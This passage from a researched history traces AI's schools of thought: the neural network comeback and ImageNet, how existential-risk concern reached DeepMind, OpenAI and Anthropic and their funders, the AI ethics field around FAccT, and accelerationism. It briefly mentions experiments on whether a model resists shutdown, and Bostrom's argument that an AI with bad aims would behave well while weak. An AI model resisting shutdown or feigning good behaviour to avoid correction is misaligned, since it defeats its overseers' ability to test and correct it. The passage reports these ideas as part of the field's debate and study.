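Cardon and colleagues collected about 65,500 publications that used symbolic vocabulary, such as "expert system", and 106,000 that used neural network vocabulary, then compared how often other work cited each group. The symbolic school led from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and neural networks led from the mid-1990s. Yet the researchers they interviewed remembered roughly 1995 to 2007 as a "colossal winter", when conferences rejected their papers and colleagues avoided lunch with Yann LeCun, who had trained networks to read handwritten postcodes.

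Both can be true, because the search terms would pick up engineers who used standard neural networks as well as researchers trying to invent better ones, and the symbolic total was falling as the market for expert systems collapsed. The winter was in machine learning, where most researchers had come to prefer support-vector machines. These worked well on small datasets and, unlike neural networks, came with a mathematical guarantee of finding the best solution to the training problem. Citation counts can show which vocabulary is spreading, but they are a poor guide to which approach specialists favor.

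Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept a small group together through these years. Its only institutional support came from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which set up a programme for it in 2004. The group behaved much like one of Frickel and Gross's movements. When a leading conference turned down its papers in 2007, it held a rival meeting at a nearby hotel and drove participants there. LeCun's talk, "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?", was a dig at colleagues who insisted on the guarantee that convex methods offer.

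Neural networks broke through in 2012 at the ImageNet contest. Teams trained their systems on the same 1.2 million labelled photographs, in 1,000 categories, and the organisers tested them on new images. A system could offer five labels for each image and was wrong only if none of them matched. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rates as 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 16.4 per cent in 2012, when Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won with a deep neural network. One researcher recalled to Cardon and colleagues that the runners-up were about ten percentage points behind. The organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), calls 2012 a turning point, and the 2013 winner also used deep networks. By 2017 the winning error rate was 2.25 per cent, against about 5 per cent for a trained person, and the organisers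 retired the task.

Companies quickly hired neural network researchers. Google bought Hinton's start-up in 2013, and LeCun went to run Facebook's AI research laboratory. Large companies also had what neural networks needed, including huge datasets and the computers to process them. Free software tools brought in programmers who had never heard the old arguments. Much of the field's growth after 2012 therefore came from recruiting people after the result that made neural networks attractive.

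### Money, machines and results

In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available machines rather than because it is better than its rivals. Symbolic programs ran well on the digital computers of the 1960s, which improved rapidly. Rosenblatt's perceptron machine stored its weights in electrical components turned by motors, a technology with little future. Forty years later, neural networks had suitable hardware too. Graphics chips do many small calculations at once, as neural networks require, and in 2009 researchers used them to train networks up to 70 times faster.

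When a colleague asked LeCun in 2012 whether the winning models differed from those of the 1980s, he reportedly answered that they were "exactly the same". That was an exaggeration, since the winners had also used a new training technique called dropout, but it supports Hooker's point that an idea can fail for decades because the machines and data it needs do not exist yet. Hardware and data alone can't explain the win, because other vision groups could buy the same chips and had the same photographs. Those groups lacked the experience with deep networks that the Canadian money had helped to preserve.

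Funding, hardware and performance therefore mattered at different times. Funding best explains why symbolic AI dominated the field after the 1960s, though the lack of a method for training multilayer neural networks also contributed. Better machines and larger datasets explain much of the timing of neural networks' comeback. Performance explains why so many opponents conceded so quickly after 2012, even though their funders and employers had not changed. It can't be tested, but more money for neural networks in the 1970s would probably have brought back-propagation forward by some years and ImageNet by rather less, because the necessary chips and photographs did not yet exist.

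### Disputes without an agreed test

ImageNet could change minds because rivals had accepted the test before they knew who would win. The neural network group first had to persuade supporters of support-vector machines, who had judged methods partly by their mathematical guarantees, that accurate predictions on messy, real-world data mattered more. In the 1960s the two sides had not agreed on a test, so Block could dismiss a task that Minsky and Papert thought decisive.

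People who disagree about existential risk from AI have no equivalent contest. A catastrophe would settle the question too late to be useful, and most people on either side would expect none to have happened yet. Precautions make that absence even harder to interpret, because if they work, sceptics can say there was never any danger. Some claims can be tested sooner, such as how fast businesses adopt AI or whether a model resists shutdown in an experiment, but the schools would have to agree beforehand on what each result would mean. Tests also can't determine how much weight future generations deserve.

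Papert saw a milder form of this problem in AI research itself. Critics of the Wright brothers' first short hop were right that it did not prove air transport would be useful, but they were poor judges of where flight was heading. Before a field finally succeeds, people need some other way to judge its early steps, and they may reasonably disagree about how to do so. The neural network researchers who prevailed in 2012 have disagreed in this way. Hinton and Bengio later became alarmed about where AI was heading, but LeCun, who had also worked on neural networks while they were out of favor and shared in their later success, did not.

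## How existential-risk concern reached founders and funders

DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build human-level AI, was founded two years before Hinton's team won the ImageNet contest in 2012. Its founders thought such a system might be dangerous, an idea few university computer scientists took seriously. The founders had encountered it in a small circle of futurists, who also helped them find their first large investor.

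### Mailing lists and the Singularity Institute

The Extropians, most active in the 1990s, were an online group of libertarian transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. *A double feature on the Extropians* names Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and Marvin Minsky, the longtime critic of the perceptron, among the prominent members. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* adds the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Julian Assange, later of WikiLeaks. These lists place Bostrom and Yudkowsky in the same discussions before either had an institutional base. The two later took the idea of dangerous superintelligence to Oxford and Silicon Valley. Because such lists pick out the people who became famous, they can't show how persuasive the discussions were.

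Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to accelerate AI, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. He then began to worry that a superintelligent system might harm people, and by 2005 the institute had moved to Silicon Valley and turned to studying the risks. He seems to have changed his mind through his own reasoning, since the AI of the time was weak and there was hardly anyone to recruit him.

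The institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, was small, and in 2011 its offices were four apartments in Berkeley. But from 2006 it ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with funding from the investor Peter Thiel, where AI researchers could meet rich people interested in the far future. Yudkowsky's essays also reached people directly. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, read one in 2009, arranged to meet him and became a donor.

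### DeepMind's first investor

Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer, met Shane Legg at University College London in 2009, according to TIME. The two founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis. Before he met Hassabis, Legg had won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute for his work on machine superintelligence. In 2011 he told an interviewer on LessWrong that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

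DeepMind's founders needed money at a time when few investors cared about AI. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to speak at the Singularity Summit, and he gave a talk there in August 2010 so that he could get a minute with Thiel. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Yudkowsky introduced the two men. Hassabis had been the second-best chess player in the world in his age group, and he planned to talk about chess, which he knew Thiel loved, to get his interest. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised.

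Thiel does not seem to have invested out of fear. At the 2009 Summit he said his biggest worry was that the Singularity, the point at which machines rapidly improve themselves beyond human level, would take too long to arrive. The introduction that led to his investment came from someone worried about AI, so a personal introduction can bring in money without changing anyone's beliefs.

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, Thiel's Founders Fund held about 27 per cent of the shares and Hassabis about 21 per cent, according to figures from the British company register in Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. Tallinn's stake was much smaller than some accounts imply. In a comment thread headed *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he pointed out that he had missed the first round and ended up with about 1 per cent.

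Hassabis seems to have passed the worry on to Elon Musk, whom he met about two years later through a conference that Thiel's fund had organised. Over lunch at SpaceX, Musk said that a colony on Mars would protect humanity from dangers on Earth, and Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow the colonists there. Metz and colleagues write that Musk had not thought of this, and that he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

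### A book, a closed meeting and a grant

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, while he was running the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He argued that a machine with roughly human ability might improve its own design and far surpass that level, perhaps too quickly for anyone to react. High intelligence would not give it good aims, because almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. His best-known example, from a 2003 paper, is a machine that converts everything it can reach into paperclips. Testing would not settle whether a machine's aims were good, because a system with bad aims would have reason to behave well while it was still weak. Bostrom concluded that people have to learn to control such a machine before they build it.

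Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, gave the argument for existential risk from AI the prestige of an Oxford professor and a university press. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Musk had already talked to DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis and invested in the company, so the book can't have been what first alarmed him. It may have mattered more to Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator. In a February 2015 blog post, Altman praised the book and called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

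Bostrom's readers and mainstream AI researchers met at a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and three others had founded the year before, hosted it. Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky attended, and so did DeepMind's three founders, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Ilya Sutskever, one of the ImageNet winners. The conference was closed to journalists, so researchers could discuss existential risk without the press reporting that they feared killer robots.

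The Future of Life Institute's January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico led to an open letter and a $10 million donation to the institute from Elon Musk. The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", in terms so mild that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all signed. That July, the institute announced about $7 million in grants to 37 projects, chosen from nearly 300 applications, with some of the money coming from Open Philanthropy. Academics could now apply for grants to work on AI safety. The number of applicants doesn't show how many were newly worried, because researchers often describe their existing work in a funder's terms.

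Few academics changed their minds in these years. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, as saying that until quite recently most academics dismissed this research as "very fringe". The concern reached a few founders and donors well before it reached most of the scientists whose methods those founders used.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

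Metz and colleagues open their history with a quarrel between Musk and Larry Page, Google's co-founder, at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Page looked forward to many kinds of intelligence competing for resources, with the best one winning. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist". A few weeks later Musk had dinner with Altman and several researchers, and OpenAI launched that December.

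Emails released in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI suggest that the plan for the laboratory began before the quarrel at the party. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he doubted anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In June he proposed a laboratory with safety as a first-class requirement. The quarrel did not produce the plan, though it may have strengthened Musk's resolve, as may his anger at losing DeepMind to Google.

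Sutskever left Google to become OpenAI's research director. In 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai" and might have done more than anyone else to accelerate human-level AI. This was partly a joke at the expense of Yudkowsky, who by then wanted development to stop, and Altman had an interest in making it. But the claim fits what others report about DeepMind's funding.

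In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected the benefit to come mainly from the partnership and only secondarily from the money, which was small beside the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had pledged. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties make it hard to separate the influence of the grant from that of personal connections, though they don't prove that the grant was a favour.

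Musk left OpenAI in 2018 after failing to take control of it. OpenAI then needed money, and in 2019 it took $1 billion from Microsoft. Amodei thought the deal was making the laboratory too commercial. Metz and colleagues report that he and other researchers unsuccessfully asked the board to remove Altman, then left. In 2021 about 15 of them started Anthropic.

Anthropic's first investors came largely from the same circle of people who feared AI. Tallinn led a $124 million round in May 2021, joined by Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, and by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency trader who was then effective altruism's most famous donor, led a second round of $580 million in April 2022. In 2023, Amazon and Google announced commercial investments of $4 billion and $2 billion, together more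 than eight times the total of the first two rounds.

### Why people who feared AI built it

Three of today's leading AI companies therefore exist partly because of people who thought AI might kill everyone. Metz and colleagues call this a paradox and say the founders justified it by a strong belief that only they could keep AI from endangering the world.

The founders see no contradiction between worrying about AI's risks and building it. Suleyman told Metz and colleagues that the aim was to "mitigate the downsides" of a technology that would bring huge benefits, never to eliminate or pause it. In his email, Altman instead assumed that somebody would build it anyway. Anthropic argues that researchers can't learn to make the most powerful models safe without studying them. It also hopes that a careful company can push its competitors to raise their standards.

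Timnit Gebru, a leading figure in AI ethics, describes the same history in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022) as a race to spread harmful systems "ironically in the name of" safety. Some people in the safety school object for their own reasons. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of an AI race in which each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions. They found that adding teams, or increasing the hostility between them, can raise the chance of disaster. OpenAI and Anthropic were each founded after a falling-out, and each added a team to the race.

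Whether a careful new company reduces the risk of catastrophe depends largely on how much it speeds up everyone else. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if a careless company builds superintelligence first and 10 per cent if a careful one does. A careful newcomer with a one-in-four chance of getting there first lowers the overall risk from 20 per cent to 17.5 per cent. But if the added competition makes every company hurry, and this raises both figures by three points, the overall risk becomes 20.5 per cent, slightly higher than it was without the newcomer. Nobody knows the real numbers, and founders have a strong incentive to be optimistic about them.

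There is some historical evidence for both sides. DeepMind's sale to Google was one of Musk's reasons for backing OpenAI, and OpenAI's deal with Microsoft led the people who founded Anthropic to leave, so companies founded for safety did give rise to rivals. But in late 2012, Hinton and his two students auctioned themselves, and Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu bid the price up to $44 million. Those bidders wanted the technology that had won the ImageNet competition, and they would probably have raced each other even without Yudkowsky's writing. Concern about extinction more plausibly affected who led the race and when it started in earnest than whether it happened at all.

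Tallinn, who invested in both DeepMind and Anthropic, has had doubts. He told Semafor in 2023 that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but "this is proliferation".

### What signatures show

By 2023 the safety school had rich supporters and three famous laboratories, but it still needed scientists to say publicly that they were worried. An open letter can help. Organisers first collect a few well-known names in private. When they publish the letter, other people learn that respected colleagues share a concern they may have kept to themselves, and admitting that concern becomes less risky. A signature can therefore reflect a belief the signer already held as easily as a new one.

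Whether people sign a public warning about AI depends on what it commits them to. Bengio, Russell and Musk signed the March 2023 pause letter, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Musk still competed with these companies through his own AI company, xAI, which he had incorporated about two weeks before the letter appeared. In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not call for a halt to any work, and the heads of all three companies signed it, along with Hinton, Bengio and several hundred others.

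Signing a letter is weak evidence that someone agrees with all of it. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then undergraduates at MIT, contacted the first hundred signatories of the pause letter, and WIRED reported that few of those they spoke to feared an imminent threat to humanity. Many wanted to slow a commercial race or start a public debate.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Most signatories were not famous, and their names counted because of where they worked. Slower development could cost their employers money and reduce the value of their own shares, which makes their warning more credible than one from someone with nothing to lose. The letter doesn't show how they came to hold this view. Some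 will have joined a company because they were already worried, and others may have become worried after seeing what its models could do.

### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton and Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun, were the safety school's two most valuable supporters. Both became publicly alarmed in the spring of 2023. If contact with the school had persuaded them, their views should have changed gradually or soon after they first met its members, whereas a change caused by new capabilities should have followed a jump in what AI could do.

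Hinton and Bengio had both known the argument for years. They had signed the mild 2015 letter, and that same year Raffi Khatchadourian of The New Yorker listened as Bostrom questioned Hinton at a meeting in Britain. Hinton already thought political systems would use advanced AI to terrorise people, but he did not expect it before 2070. When Bostrom asked why he went on with the research, Hinton said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". Bengio had Krueger as a graduate student at his institute in Montreal years before most academics would discuss the subject.

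In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio changed their views mainly on how soon AI might match or surpass people. Hinton told The New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. The newest language models from Google and OpenAI had impressed him, and so had the ability of digital models to share what they learn. Thousands of identical copies of a model can each train on different data and then pool the changes to their weights, so every copy benefits from all the training. People can pass on knowledge only slowly, by talking and writing. Hinton had hoped to build computers that worked more like brains, but came to suspect that digital ones were better. Bengio told a US Senate committee that July that human-level AI, once thought to be decades or even centuries away, might be only years or a couple of decades away. He dated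 his change of mind to the months after the release of ChatGPT.

The timing suggests that new capabilities changed both men's minds, since they had stayed calm through eight years of contact but became alarmed after a few months with better models. Their own accounts agree, though people can misjudge what changed their minds, and greater public attention in the same months made alarm more respectable. But the new models were not enough by themselves to alarm an expert. LeCun had signed the same letter in 2015 and saw the same models in 2023, yet he concluded that language models lacked any real understanding of the physical world and were nowhere near human level.

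The safety school's networks also mattered because they had supplied the argument long before it seemed urgent, so a researcher who suddenly expected superintelligence within 20 years already knew why that might be bad. They also supplied organisations ready to publish a statement within weeks. Jobs affected who spoke publicly. Hinton, one of the most worried people in the field, said he had not signed the pause letter in March because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had left Google, which he did in May.

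### Effective altruism and the companies

The personal ties that helped start these companies have since led to distrust of the people who have them. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruists are so closely tied to the companies, and so willing to let AI take over the future, that humanists should lead instead. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine supported by the Center for AI Safety, so the dispute is partly among people who fear the same disaster.

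Karnofsky, who directed Open Philanthropy when it made the OpenAI grant, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and works at the company. Transformer describes similar ties around METR, a non-profit that tests the leading laboratories' models. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from those laboratories, and it has hired from organisations in the effective altruism movement. Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, says people mostly handle these conflicts in good faith, but that the ties create at least the appearance of a conflict of interest. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) goes much further, calling Anthropic "basically an EA organization". Dario Amodei now distances himself from the movement.

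The Trump administration has nearly the opposite complaint. It accuses effective altruists of spreading "doom" to get AI regulated. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes critics who consider this accusation a distraction from growing public concern about the risks. Both complaints could be partly right, since a movement can push for regulation and still be reluctant to see a friendly company stopped.

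Leaders of the movement had answered some of this before Williams wrote. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), published ten days earlier, Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism says it would be "false to say EA is AI safety", and that global health and development has received much more money for many years. That is a fair reply to people who treat the movement as a front for AI companies, but it doesn't answer Williams, because donors who buy malaria nets can't restrain Anthropic, and the people who might be able to are those with ties to the company. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist at one of the movement's conferences, offered a better defence, that without these pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously even now. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, had argued a year before in *Effective altruism in the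 age of AGI* that more members should work on neglected problems other than technical safety. If they did, fewer of them would depend on the laboratories for jobs and access to models, though that was not his reason.

People close to the companies have tried to restrain them from inside, mostly without success. DeepMind's founders wanted any buyer to accept a ban on military use and an independent board to oversee human-level AI. They turned down a bigger payout from Facebook because it refused these terms, which Google accepted. Hodson describes a contract that gave the board control of DeepMind's most important technology. But The Wall Street Journal reported that in 2021 Google ended talks about giving the laboratory more independence. In 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to use AI for weapons, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, two of whose members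 had links to effective altruism, dismissed Altman, but it took him back within five days under pressure from investors and staff.

In each case the insiders had formal powers that they could not use, or did not keep, once the company's owners or employees objected. This supports Williams's doubt that being close to a company brings control over it. It is weaker evidence that a more independent movement would do better, because the outsiders who called for a pause in March 2023 did not get one either.

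## How AI ethics, accelerationism and the normal-technology view built support

In December 2014, a few months after Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the researchers Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held a one-day workshop in Montreal about software already in use. Banks, employers and police forces had begun using programs trained on past data to help decide whom to lend to, hire or watch. The workshop's notice, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, cites a White House review from that year, which had raised the possibility that such decisions could discriminate. Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who had left a job in industry in 2011 to study these questions, attended. In a blog post, mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), O'Neil recalled that hardly anyone else seemed to be thinking about them back then.

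### AI ethics gets a conference

An argument over a program used in American criminal courts gave computer scientists a technical reason to care about fairness. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined the program, COMPAS, which courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have been rated higher risk. The company that sold COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

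Both claims can be true at once. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. A program flags 50 people in group A, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 people in group B, of whom 12 do. The flags are equally accurate in both groups, since 60 per cent of the people flagged reoffend. But among the people who do not reoffend, the program wrongly flags 20 of 50 in group A, or 40 per cent, and only 8 of 80 in group B, or 10 per cent. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable when groups reoffend at different rates and predictions are imperfect. Part of a dispute about racism was now a mathematical problem that theorists could work on within their own discipline. Chouldechova and Kleinberg later joined the steering committee of the field's main conference.

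That conference grew out of the workshops and opened in February 2018 at New York University's law school. FAccT (2018) announced more than 450 attendees from computer science, statistics, law and the social sciences. The organisers changed its name from FAT* to FAccT in 2020. That year they also added separate tracks for law and for the social sciences and humanities, and sessions in which participants criticised the field, as *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (2020) describes.

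The best-known paper from the first conference was "Gender Shades" by Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research. They tested three commercial programs that classified people by sex from photographs. The usual test collections contained mostly light-skinned faces, so they assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8 and 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women.

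Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the "Gender Shades" test in 2019. The three companies named in the first study, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese firm Megvii, had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos, which the first study had not tested, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for darker-skinned women. This is unusually good evidence that a school of thought changed what companies did, because it allows a comparison with firms that had not faced the same publicity. It isn't a proper experiment, since nobody assigned the companies to the two groups at random or measured Amazon and Kairos earlier.

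FAccT (2026) reported a record 985 submissions to the conference, up from 812 the year before, and accepted 325. Authors chose evaluation as the main subject for 115 of the accepted papers and "power and practice" for only 40. The programme therefore contains much more work on measuring AI systems than on analysing corporate power, which is what outsiders know the school for.

### "Stochastic Parrots" and Google

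By 2020 Gebru was leading Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. They wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper about the risks of ever-larger language models, with others including Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, two linguists at the University of Washington. "Stochastic Parrots" pointed out that training these models used a lot of energy, and that the people likely to suffer most from climate change were the least likely to benefit from the models. The models learned from text scraped from the internet, which over-represented the views of people who already had the most influence, and nobody had documented what was in it. The paper's most famous passage described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning. The paper argued that readers would wrongly assume someone meant the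 output because it was fluent.

Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. Gebru asked for an explanation and set conditions for staying. On 2 December 2020 Google replied that it accepted her resignation, but Gebru says it fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored recent work on saving energy and reducing bias. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, and the following month FAccT published the paper and suspended Google's sponsorship.

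The dispute made the paper famous far beyond the field, so nobody can tell how many readers it would have won on its own. The label "stochastic parrot" also helped, and the American Dialect Society chose it as its AI-related word of the year in 2023. The phrase is now a poor description of what language models can do, since AI has solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. The paper's points about energy, biased text and undocumented data don't depend on that description.

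Gebru opened the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) exactly a year after leaving Google. It started with about $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, the Kapor Center, the Open Society Foundations and others. That was roughly an eighth of what Open Philanthropy had granted OpenAI in 2017. Some of these foundations have since formed a larger coalition, Humanity AI. DAIR's researchers can criticise any company without asking an employer first, though they still need foundations to renew their grants. They also criticise the other schools. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* presents Gebru and Émile Torres's argument that the ideologies behind the pursuit of human-level AI descend from eugenics, and quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists and accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

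### The dispute over company sponsorship

FAccT's researchers study the technology industry, which has also helped fund the conference. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) reported that, as of 2020, FAccT had received money from at least one large technology company every year since it began. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) argued that this funding helps companies advertise their commitment to ethics without having to face the people their products have hurt.

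Their main example is a paper that FAccT accepted in 2021. Pymetrics sold a program that scored job applicants by how closely their test results resembled those of an employer's successful staff. The company set the scope of an audit of the program and paid researchers at Northeastern University to carry it out. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for Pymetrics, including its chief executive. The audit found that the program met an American guideline under which each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Pymetrics then advertised its product as "independently audited".

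The authors disclosed all this in the published version, as Young and colleagues acknowledge. But reviewers had not seen the authors' names, and FAccT did not yet require funding disclosures at the review stage. Christo Wilson, the lead academic author, also sat on the conference's executive committee when it accepted the paper. Young and colleagues doubt that the authors would have submitted the paper if the program had failed the audit. Withholding failed audits would distort the published record even if every published audit were accurate. In medicine, large reviews have found that company-funded trials favour the sponsor's product more often than other trials do. Nobody had made such a comparison for FAccT, so Young and colleagues had only a plausible mechanism and one good case. They asked for a public register of research funding across the field, many more places for activists, and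 sessions to discuss disagreements openly.

Complaints also came from within the conference. *Four Years of FAccT* (Laufer and colleagues, 2022) anonymously surveyed 60 authors, reviewers and organisers, and industry influence was a major theme in their responses. One participant warned against giving key positions to researchers from large companies. Another worry was that FAccT might cut people interested in values off from the rest of computer science, which is an argument for keeping some ties to industry.

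The FAccT conference published its 2022 accounts as part of a review it commissioned of its sponsorship policy. The event's essential costs were $386,500, and registration fees raised only $187,000, according to Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023), in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*. Sponsors gave $365,000, 71 per cent of it from companies. The steering committee had voted to refuse money from Google and Meta but took $75,000 from DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company. Eighteen of the committee's 72 members had ties to companies that often sponsored the event, seven of them to Microsoft. Barocas, by then a Microsoft researcher, noted his own conflict of interest in the review.

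Barocas and Hildebrandt did not recommend giving up company money, which they saw as a kind of tax on the firms that cause many of the problems the FAccT conference studies. Taking more foundation money instead could deprive advocacy groups that have no other source of funding, and foundations themselves invest in technology companies. They proposed capping each sponsor at 20 per cent of total sponsorship and barring committee members from voting on their own employers. FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* still offers companies a $75,000 package with a large logo and eight free places, but it gives sponsors no say over papers or speakers and states that accepting money implies no endorsement.

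These rules prevent a sponsor from choosing papers, but they don't stop researchers from letting hopes of a job at Microsoft, or the need for a company's data, influence which questions they ask. Such jobs matter because the school has few of its own outside universities. *Shaping a Profession, Building a Community* (2025), based on interviews and a roundtable with technologists at civil society organisations, found that they wanted a stronger community and a more established profession. Researchers in this field have also lost public money since 2025, when the US National Science Foundation began cancelling grants for work on diversity and misinformation.

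### Accelerationism spreads online

Accelerationists built support on social media. They had no academic field to reform and needed no grants. Based Beff Jezos, the pseudonymous account that launched e/acc in 2022, posted jokes and slogans about thermodynamics, and people joined by adding "e/acc" to their user names. Among them were Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator. In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and founded the chip company Extropic. The company's name echoes the Extropians, the mailing-list group in which Bostrom and Yudkowsky discussed superintelligence in the 1990s.

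Andreessen gave the movement its most widely read text in October 2023. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* is a list of beliefs, most of them a sentence or two long, that runs to about 5,000 words. He starts from the standard economic argument that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology has no natural limit. He argues that free markets are the best way to find out what people want, so governments should not direct them. He also argues that AI can help solve almost any problem, including fatal ones, so anyone who delays it shares the blame for deaths it would have prevented.

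The weak point in this argument is the last step. Delaying AI would allow deaths it could have prevented but also avoid deaths it could have caused, and the manifesto counts only the former. Andreessen denies that the latter are likely. He includes "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety" among the slogans of what he calls a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society, so he groups the AI safety and AI ethics schools together as enemies, though their members often regard each other as rivals. Jezos heads a list of the movement's "patron saints".

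Nobody has produced a useful count of accelerationists. Adding "e/acc" to a user name is easy, and founders looking for investment had a reason to do it once investors such as Andreessen and Tan had. Investors may also prefer to fund founders who share their outlook. So the view could become more visible among start-ups through persuasion, selection or self-interest, and nobody can tell which from social media profiles.

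Podcasts also helped spread the message. In July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz said on their own podcast that they were supporting Donald Trump, partly because of the Biden administration's policies on AI and cryptocurrency. The investor David Sacks had interviewed Trump on the *All-In* podcast the month before. After winning the election, Trump made Sacks the White House's AI and cryptocurrency adviser and gave another AI post to Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen and Horowitz's firm. On returning to office, Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI. Accelerationism was only a few years old and had no institutes, but it gained influence at the centre of government, mainly because its patrons were rich, well known and early supporters of Trump.

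But not all of its allies in government were accelerationists. Populists in Trump's coalition distrust the technology industry, and Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how the activist Laura Loomer attacked Krishnan's appointment before the administration took office. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although the industry's supporters had pushed for the ban. The school's election network, Leading the Future, began with more than $100 million but received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

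### The 2026 campaign against effective altruism

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning about AI that drew more than 170 million views. Within about two days the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", according to Fortune (2026), and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. The heads of several AI companies then called for ways to slow, or "pace", the most advanced work.

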